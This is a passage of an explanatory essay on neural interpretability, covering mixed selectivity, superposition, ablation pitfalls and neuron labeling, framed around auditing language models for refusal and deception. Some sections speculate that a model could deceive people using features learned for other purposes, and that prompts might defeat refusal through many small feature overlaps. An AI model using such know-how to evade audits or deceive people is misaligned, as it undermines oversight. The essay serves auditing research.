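Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, found that brains can keep much of both. Two monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct action and the reward depended on which of two contexts applied, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways.

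The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and tested each of the 35 divisions of the eight conditions in two ways. For ordinary decoding, they trained a decoder on trials from all eight conditions and tested it on other trials from the same conditions. For cross-condition generalization, they tested it on conditions left out of training. In the period before an image appeared, most divisions were decodable, but very few generalized. Context and reward generalized best, along with the monkey's action in the prefrontal areas. The team found a similar compromise in simulated networks trained by backpropagation.

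Just after the image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization was at chance. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on probes. If a population has so many dimensions that almost any division of the prompts is decodable, a probe that separates deceptive from honest answers is poor evidence that the model represents deception as a category. Success on new kinds of prompts is better evidence. Generalization was also more closely related to the monkeys' behavior, since for context it was lower on error trials, while ordinary decoding didn't change significantly.

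### Too many mixtures

No network can mix everything. $V$ two-valued variables have $2^V$ combinations, so reaching the maximum dimensionality with 20 variables would take about a million neurons. But most combinations never matter. If ten of the variables are relevant to one task and the other ten to a different task, $2^{10} + 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ neurons are enough.

Something then has to select which variables to mix and when. Tye and colleagues call this selection gating, and they suggest that electrical rhythms and chemicals such as dopamine could do it in brains, in addition to the ordinary wiring between neurons.

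Gating would make it even riskier to rely on a narrow set of test prompts in an audit, because a neuron with a clear, harmless role in ordinary conversation might have another role in a different context.

### How superposition arises in toy models

Superposition gives a different reason why neurons might be hard to label. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network receives a list of feature values $x$, compresses it into a shorter vector $h = Wx$, and tries to reconstruct the original as

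$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $b$ is a set of adjustable offsets. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. The researchers controlled how often each feature was present, and how heavily errors on it counted in the training loss, which they called its importance.

Two features interfere when their directions aren't at right angles, because reading one also picks up part of the other. If the directions point away from each other, the unwanted part is negative, and the ReLU removes it as long as only one of the features is present. Without the ReLU, these networks gain nothing by storing more features than they have dimensions.

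In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out a case with two features, A and B, and only one dimension. Each feature is either present or absent, and is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. They treat the features as equally important. To let importance vary, suppose an error on A adds 1 to the loss and an error on B adds $I$.

| What the dimension stores | When errors occur | Expected loss |
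|---|---|---|
| Only A | When B is present | $pI$ |
| Only B | When A is present | $p$ |
| A as +1 and B as −1 | When both are present and cancel out | $p^2(1 + I)$ |

Sharing the dimension has the lowest loss when

$p < \min(1, I) / (1 + I)$

If features A and B are equally important, sharing a dimension is best whenever $p$, the probability that each feature is active, is below one half. If B is ten times as important as A, sharing is best only when $p$ is below 1/11. Above that threshold, the network gives the dimension to B and drops A.

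Elhage and colleagues saw these outcomes in trained networks, with sharp transitions between them. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important in a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In networks with more features, the less important ones started sharing dimensions first, but the most important ones also shared once features were rare enough.

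The researchers wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Cammarata's 2026 challenge to superposition is another reason for caution.

### How superposition differs from mixed selectivity

Nonlinear mixing and superposition both involve neurons that respond to several things, but Shi and colleagues distinguish them by what each is good for. Nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions that a population's activity occupies, which helps a linear readout classify combinations. Superposition fits more recoverable features into a fixed number of dimensions.

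The examples above show that nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition can each occur without the other. In the exclusive-or network, $r_3$ mixes $S$ and $C$ nonlinearly, but there is no superposition because no two quantities share a neuron. In the one-dimensional network, A and B share a neuron, but the stored value is A minus B, which is linear mixed selectivity, and the only nonlinear step is in the readout.

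Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition or nonlinear mixing. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored at right angles to each other, but rotated by 45° from the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, though the features don't interfere. Neurons can also pick up several features by chance at the start of training and keep them, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

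Mixing can make it harder to recover the original variables. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2015 analysis in which Orhan and Ma simulated neurons that average their responses to several stimuli. This mixing reduced the accuracy of recovering each stimulus more than cutting the strength of every neuron's response in half did. But Orhan and Ma assumed that every variable has a value on every trial, whereas superposition works because most features are absent most of the time.

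Widening the layer would reduce superposition by giving features room for their own directions, but a model that has to compute exclusive-or would still need a nonlinear mixture. The side effects of ablation should also differ, because removing $r_3$ affects only functions of $S$ and $C$, while removing a dimension that holds superposed features could damage several unrelated abilities.

### Predictions for refusal and deception

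These ideas suggest where a model might keep its safety functions, but these are only predictions, and they come from models much simpler than a transformer.

If superposition is common, how often a model uses a feature should strongly affect whether that feature shares its dimension. Suppose a feature for harmful requests is present on one token in a thousand and competes for a dimension with an equally rare feature. By the formula above, the harmful-request feature gets the dimension to itself only if it is more than 999 times as important as the other feature. Rarely used safety features should therefore usually share their dimensions with other features.

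Mixed selectivity suggests considering how many different tasks need a function, as well as how often it occurs. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* (2024) treats functional specialization as a complement to mixed selectivity. Functional specialization is the idea that circuits become dedicated to computations that many tasks use. Refusal is a good test case because it is rare in ordinary text but applies to many subjects, such as weapons, drugs and malware. Superposition predicts that refusal's components are shared, while functional specialization predicts that they are dedicated. Strategic lying is rare and may work differently each time, so neither theory gives much reason to expect dedicated components for it.

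In these models, a feature's importance is its effect on training loss, which may have little to do with how much a developer cares about the function. A refusal feature improves few predictions while a model is learning to predict general text. Later training that rewards refusals makes the feature more frequent and more important, so superposition predicts that it will move toward having its own direction. Mixed selectivity has no direct counterpart to importance, but Tye and colleagues point out that a trained network may need only a few specific mixtures. This suggests that intensive training on refusal would also make the mixing more specific.

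Developers don't usually train models to deceive, and the toy networks learn only features that help reduce the loss. A model might therefore deceive people using features it learned for other purposes, such as representing what a reader believes. Those features would be necessary for deception but not specific to it, and removing them would also damage honest conversation.

The clearest prediction from mixed selectivity is that context-dependent judgments require nonlinear mixing when one factor reverses the effect of another. For example, helping someone publish a patient's medical records is harmful and helping to keep them private is fine, but the reverse is true for evidence of a dangerous product defect. Many other combinations don't require nonlinear mixing. A dangerous topic and a malicious purpose, for instance, can simply add up until they pass the threshold for refusal.

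If a model gets all four of these cases right, some of its neurons must respond to combinations. A neuron that detected the harmful cases would have the same average activity for publishing as for hiding, and for medical records as for product defects, so comparing averages would not reveal it, as in the altered monkey data. Kira and colleagues found such neurons spread very unevenly across mouse cortex, so it's hard to guess where they would be in a model.

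Superposition predicts a different problem when features combine, because the ReLU filters out interference only if few features are present at once. A prompt that activates many harmless features, each overlapping slightly with the direction for refusal, could add up to a large push for or against refusing. Shi and colleagues report a similar effect in the toy networks, whose vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. If language models have the same weakness, some prompts will defeat refusal through the sum of many small overlaps, and an auditor won't find a single component responsible.

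## What removing parts can and cannot show

Much of the early evidence for localization in brains came from injuries. If people lose their speech after damage to one region, that region is probably necessary for speech. Ablation, which removes parts of a language model, relies on the same reasoning. It is far more precise than an injury but can still lead to a wrong conclusion. One way to find out how often this happens is to try the method on a machine that people already understand.

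### A microprocessor that runs three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the Atari video game console's chip. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviors. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, and counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the first frame.

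| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, and games are different lists of instructions for those circuits, so no part of the chip is specifically for Donkey Kong. Removing one transistor could still stop Donkey Kong and neither of the other two games tested. This would happen if the transistor handled negative numbers and only Donkey Kong's start-up code needed one. A neuroscientist might then call it the Donkey Kong transistor, but removing it would also stop any fourth game that needed negative numbers. The transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong, but it looks specific to that game only because the experiment included so few games.

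Damaging a transistor might also make a game fail even if the game never needed that transistor, because a transistor that is stuck on can send false signals to other circuits.

The choice of component matters too. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a neuropsychologist who tests a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. All the ones with display problems have damaged video cards, so she concludes that the video card is necessary for video. She's right, because engineers divide computers by function at the level of cards, though not at the level of transistors. The parable's point is that her map doesn't explain how a computer works, but an auditor who only wanted to disable the display could still use it. With a language model, nobody knows in advance whether neurons, heads or layers are more like cards or transistors.

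### How ordinary neurons can look specialized

Apparent specificity can also come from the way a researcher chooses what to remove. Take 100 neurons whose activities $x_i$ are independent and have equal variance. Two functions read from all of them:

$A = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_{100}x_{100}, \quad B = b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{100}x_{100}$

In a network whose weights are all drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution, no neuron is specialized for anything. An experimenter then removes the ten neurons whose weights for A are largest in absolute value.

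Since the neurons are independent, the fraction of A's variance that disappears is the fraction of A's squared weight that these ten neurons hold. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the largest tenth lie beyond $t = 1.645$ in either direction. With $\varphi$ as the Gaussian density and $\Phi$ as its cumulative distribution, their expected share of the squared weight is about

$2[t\varphi(t) + 1 - \Phi(t)] = 2(1.645 \times 0.103 + 0.05) \approx 0.44$

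A loses about 44% of its variance. B's weights are unrelated to A's, so B loses only about 10% on average. If a function fails only when it loses more than a quarter of its variance, A fails and B still works.

Removing the ten neurons with the largest weights for B has the opposite effect, stopping B and sparing A. This pattern, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, appears even though both functions use all 100 neurons. Neuropsychologists have often taken it as strong evidence that two functions have separate mechanisms.

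Removing different numbers of neurons, always starting with the largest weights for A, makes the lack of specialization easier to see:

| Neurons removed | Variance lost by A | Variance lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 5% |
| 10 | 44% | 10% |
| 20 | 65% | 20% |
| 50 | 93% | 50% |

In the table, A's loss keeps growing well past ten neurons, and B loses exactly as much as it would if the neurons were chosen at random. If A used only ten neurons and B used none of them, removing those ten would bring A's loss to 100% and leave B's at zero.

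### Clusters in networks trained on many tasks

Engineers assigned the microprocessor's circuits their functions, whereas a neural network's units acquire theirs during training. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back into one another, on 20 related tasks. They found clusters of units that were active in similar sets of tasks. Silencing a cluster harmed the tasks that shared a particular computation but not the others.

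Five years later, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, explained why. They trained networks on 15 tasks. In one, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. Both tasks used the same ring of stable states. The network's activity settled at a point on the ring and stayed there, so its position stored the direction. The researchers call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. Networks nearly ten times larger still shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

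The researchers then silenced clusters of units. Silencing one harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. In the memory tasks, the network still processed the cue almost normally, but the ring no longer rotated into a position where the output units could read it. Silencing another harmed tasks that required a response in the opposite direction and had little effect on the rest.

These clusters are specialized for steps that several tasks share. But a researcher who tested only one task with a delay would have concluded that the first cluster was specific to that task. An auditor could make the same mistake with refusal. If removing some components stops a model from refusing, those components might detect violent content, which the model also needs to do when it summarizes the news.

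The type of unit determines whether the clusters are visible. When units could only have positive activity, each motif used its own group of units. When activity ranged from −1 to 1, similar clusters existed but didn't line up with individual units, so removing units one at a time could make the network look disorganized when it isn't. Neurons in many current language models can also have negative activations, so an auditor shouldn't assume that any clusters will line up with individual neurons.

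*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* reports experiments that silenced each cluster in turn and others that left only one cluster active. The latter test whether a single cluster is sufficient, which most lesion studies don't test.

### Attention heads that one skill depends on

Language models can also lose one skill while keeping most others. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off random sets of attention heads and used regression to estimate how much each head mattered to a skill, such as mathematics or writing code. Removing the five heads that mattered most cut performance on that skill by up to 60%, while performance on unrelated benchmarks stayed mostly the same.

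The Gaussian example doesn't easily explain this. If a model had 1,000 heads with Gaussian weights, the top five would hold only about 5% of the squared weight, so the skill does seem to be concentrated. But measuring the skill by accuracy can exaggerate how concentrated it is. A model gets a multi-step math problem wrong if it makes a mistake at any step, so mild damage could lower its math score much more than its score on a multiple-choice test.

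When Bair and colleagues kept the important heads and removed most of the others, the models did poorly, so the important heads, though necessary, were not sufficient. The team also found "universal heads", whose removal harmed many skills at once. A researcher who used only a math benchmark could easily mistake one of these for a math head.

The regression assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up, and it treats any interaction between heads as noise. That assumption fails when one head takes over for a removed head.

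### Parts that compensate for a missing one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers of a language model often compensate for an ablated one. They tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top-ranked next word. They also measured its total effect, which is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers respond.

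For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose information they might have used. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated by contributing more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less. This compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some people had suspected as the cause. They warn that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect.

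Backup components are also hard to find by removing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. These heads help choose the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model scored 0.60 at identifying the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered, scored 0.94. A model could have backups for refusal or deception that ordinary ablation would miss in the same way.

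Compensation can occur even when no component is completely removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found it after reducing the numerical precision of some heads' weights, which developers do to make models cheaper to run. It even happens in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the layer just before them added, and cancel more when that layer added more.

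### What counts as switching a neuron off

Compensation may not be a response to damage if layers oppose each other all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four models that classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the verdict. Many other components, which the researchers call counterweights, worked against the verdict even when the model was undamaged.

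Instead of simply switching off the main neurons, they varied the strength of the true-or-false signal, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons are untouched, at 0 they don't distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have the activation from the opposite statement. In that range, a downstream component's contribution to the verdict was roughly a straight line:

$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$

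Here $c$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. If $c = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$, the counterweight contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who measured only those two points might think a backup had switched on, when the contribution rose only because the signal it offsets was gone. Of the 81 components and directions the team tested downstream of the main neurons, 68 followed this pattern, and 52 of those were counterweights.

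The same scale shows why setting a neuron to zero can be misleading. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement puts it at $\lambda = -2$, well past the value for "false". On the false statement, zero is at $\lambda = 2$, which doubles the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Using the neuron's average activation instead avoids this on average, but not for every pair of statements.

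One or two neurons account for half of a verdict about truth, which looks much more like localization than the Gaussian example does. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only this one task, so their result doesn't establish that the neurons do nothing else. These also aren't necessarily neurons for lying, because they bear only on how a model represents what is true, which He and colleagues treat as a separate question from how it represents an intention to deceive.

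### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the common assumption that knowing where a model stores something shows where to change it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and located each fact by causal tracing. They first scrambled the model's representation of the subject so that it could no longer answer. In one example, scrambling "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time. Layers that bring the answer back presumably store the fact.

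They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts that traced strongly to that layer were slightly harder to change there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

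This is partly because the editing method worked so well. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Tracing helped most clearly when the goal was to get the right answer from a scrambled subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

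Many layers could store a given fact, and an edit to one layer might override what the others contribute. So a successful edit is evidence that changing that layer is enough to change the answer, but not that the layer stored the fact. Likewise, if an auditor stops a model from refusing by changing one layer, the computation that normally produces refusals may be elsewhere in the model.

More recent work supports tracing somewhat more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in blanks rather than write from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to MLP blocks in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying the edits. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that localized layers do matter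 for making a model forget a particular person without damaging its other knowledge. It found those layers by combining tracing with weight transplants and measurements of interference. These results are compatible with the 2023 finding, because tracing can identify a good region on average and still be a poor guide to the best layer for a particular fact.

### Controls for a removal study

If a model stops refusing after an auditor removes ten heads, the auditor should also remove ten heads at random, many times, to find out how much damage it does to remove any ten heads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a 2026 paper on how models recover from corrupted text, uses a similar design, with random sets of heads of several sizes at every layer.

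Random heads may do very little, though, so the auditor also needs a comparison group from the same layers that is about as active and matters about as much for predicting ordinary text. It also helps to compare against ten heads chosen by the same procedure for an unrelated skill, since picking the heads with the largest effects makes any group look special. The auditor should choose heads on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another, so that heads that scored high by chance don't inflate the result.

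Neither of these controls would show that the chosen neurons in the Gaussian example are not specific to A. Removing ten random neurons reduces A by only 10%, which makes the chosen ten look even more special. But removing the chosen ten also reduces every other function by 10%, just as a random removal would. If they were specific to A, removing them would leave the other functions unchanged. The auditor therefore has to test many other functions and compare their losses with those from random removals, not with the loss of refusal.

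Some of those functions should be close to refusal, such as recognizing a threat in a novel or declining to answer for lack of information. How a function fails also matters. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* silenced clusters in a network trained on five tasks and measured separately how many trials the network completed and how accurate it was on the completed trials. For refusal, the auditor could separately measure whether the model still recognizes a harmful request and whether it still writes coherent replies. A model that stops refusing because it can only produce gibberish hasn't lost its refusal mechanism in any useful sense.

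Finally, the auditor should remove heads gradually. Removing one head, then two, then five shows whether the damage levels off once a small group is gone or keeps growing, as it does in the Gaussian example. Weakening the heads by degrees, rather than setting them to zero, shows whether the damage comes from losing their signal or from introducing an unnatural value. If the model still refuses, the auditor should repeat the search with the main heads already removed, because backups may only show up then.

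## Whether single neurons in language models have one job

An auditor with a reliable label for every neuron in a model could search the labels for refusal or deception instead of removing parts of the model and watching for damage. In 2023, labeling neurons this reliably looked close to hopeless. OpenAI researchers used language models to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable, by their most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers graded neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

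Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, Cammarata published a very different estimate for a modern language model, that roughly 90% of the things counted have one main job. The two percentages come from different models, tools and standards of success, so they can't be compared directly. Part of the argument for the newer estimate comes from an old image classifier.

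### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, from 2014, contains a neuron that seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how researchers could have misread the neuron. They used an algorithm that generates whatever image activates a neuron most strongly. The training photos included many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else.

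Cammarata forced the generated images to activate the network more like real photos do, and also looked at what drives the neuron in the negative direction. On this interpretation, the neuron responds positively to V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame or the spray from a fireboat, and negatively to round things like balls and wheels.

Cammarata also retracts the example that introduced superposition to the field. In 2020 he and Chris Olah described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could supposedly recover it. He now says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. The "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including many cars in photos. As far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

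These corrections concern two examples. A more general test is to remove neurons, since under superposition a network short of neurons should store unrelated features together. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were readable but had broader jobs, and one had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

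This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but the features in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks had nothing in common, so the networks couldn't merge them into a more general feature. They could only store the features separately, let them overlap, or drop some. Curves at different angles can merge into "curve" with little loss. It's less clear what a network does with two rare features that share no useful category.

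Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In these versions, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Researchers had previously found almost no such neurons in that layer. So the old architecture and tools caused at least some of the difficulty in interpreting neurons.

### Why each neuron counts twice

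The 90% estimate is for "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in models like this one compute their activation as a product:

$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h) \times (u \cdot h)$

Here $h$ is the input from the residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are fixed vectors learned in training, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1 + e^{-x})$. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. The first factor therefore works as a gate. The neuron adds almost nothing unless the gate is open, in which case the second factor determines the size and sign of the activation.

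This product is also a form of nonlinear mixing. If the gate opened for true statements and the second factor measured an instruction to lie, the neuron would be active only when both were present, like $r_3$ in the exclusive-or example. It could still have the single job of detecting that combination.

Counting poles makes the percentage higher than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Whether those neurons have one job or two depends on how a job is defined. The cat-and-car neuron could have one job (measuring how pointed a shape is) or two (detecting V shapes and detecting round ones).

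### How the threshold changes the answer

Cammarata estimates that about 7% of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and about 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose 1,000 passages activate such a neuron. The 20 about the *Titanic* activate it to more than half its maximum, 180 about other voyages to between a fifth and a half, and 800 about old technology to less than a fifth. The share of passages about the *Titanic* can then be accurately measured as 100% if we count only activations above half the maximum, 10% if we count those above a fifth, and 2% if we count them all.

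The result also depends on what a researcher counts as one concept. Cammarata gives the example of similar idioms in two languages, which could count as one or two. Some apparent extra jobs are mistakes by the tool. The *Titanic* neuron responded to passages that seemed unrelated, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The tool missed this connection because it used only the preceding text.

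In closer checks, which used small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. This doesn't show that each neuron had one job, since a neuron with three related jobs would also count.

Cammarata is less interested in the count than in why things share a neuron. His explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

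But people are good at inventing such connections, and a determined reader can often link two random concepts. Tracking how a neuron develops during training, as Cammarata did for some neurons, is a better check than looking at it only after training. Another check would be to combine the activations of two unrelated neurons and see how often raters claim to find a connection.

A true explanation of this kind may still not be enough for an auditor. Someone who labeled the neuron "iy" would not have predicted that it fires on "do it yourself". If a neuron for violent threats had also come to fire on sports commentary, its activation would not be a reliable sign of a threat, even if the auditor knew how that happened.

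Several researchers doubted that the essay changed much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internal workings. His figure is compatible with the 90% figure, because researchers could label most of a model's parts and still understand very little of what they do together. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

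### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's technical paper came out three weeks after Potts's objection and tested explanations by making predictions from them. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter on any one token. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on each token, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This gives some support to Cammarata's habit of setting the weak activations aside.

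But an average can hide damage to a rare function. If the original loss were 2 per token, a 2.9% rise would add 0.058. If all of that rise fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about 1/330 of the probability it did before. Refusals make up a small part of ordinary text, so a small rise in average loss is weak evidence that the model can still refuse.

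Next, the team looked at what each neuron does within circuits. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

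Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token. Where activations were high, putting these simulated values in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
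- A model used the description to write new text, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is the most impressive, because a vague or lucky description would probably fail it. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a description such as "dangerous chemicals" would separate a neuron's passages from random text even if the neuron responded to all of chemistry. The judge would need passages about harmless chemicals to tell whether the neuron responds only to dangerous ones.

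False alarms are a further problem when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and a judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 1,000 passages, the judge will probably flag the one where the neuron fires and about 50 others, so only about one flag in 50 will be correct. An auditor searching a large body of text for a rare behavior would need far better accuracy.

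The choice of text matters too, because safety audits are mostly about unusual situations, where a description that works only on ordinary text could fail. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing the methods on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), gibberish, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

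### How many neurons one token needs

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. When inneratom-ai allowed 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss, the number of neurons needed for each token rose with size in every family of dense models, which have no separate experts:

| Family | Neurons per token, smallest model | Neurons per token, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14,000 (270 million parameters) | 286,000 (27 billion) |
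| Qwen3 | 31,000 (0.6 billion) | 187,000 (14 billion) |
| OLMo | 45,000 (1 billion) | 105,000 (7 billion) |
| Granite | 121,000 (2 billion) | 170,000 (8 billion) |

The Goodfire figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced it to 12%.

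The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so if those are mostly legal terms, the neuron will respond mostly to legal terms. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet checked the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. It has announced a test of the 90% claim but hasn't yet published it.

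This is all consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, but it makes that claim less useful to someone checking a large model by hand. If 3% of the active poles in the largest Gemma model could not be explained, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would still be active on each token.

### Circuits made of neurons

A single task may need far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should continue with "are" and "is". The score $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the wrong one.

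They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. If $m_M$ is the score of the intact model, $m_C$ the score with only the circuit working, and $m_0$ the score with every neuron set to its average, then

$\text{faithfulness} = (m_C - m_0) / (m_M - m_0)$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The researchers also tested completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both tests, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the verb. Circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features did no better.

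Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP block outputs, where the contributions of all its neurons are already summed. Arora and colleagues used the activations $a_i$ from before that sum, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Agreement takes 200 neurons while a token needs tens of thousands because the two experiments measure different things. Setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to carry the difference between singular and plural. The attention heads also keep working. Similarly, an auditor might find a few hundred neurons that determine whether a model refuses or complies, even though writing the refusal takes many more.

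These neurons are nearly sufficient and necessary for agreement, but they might also do other jobs, such as tracking how many people are in a story. The benchmark wouldn't show this.

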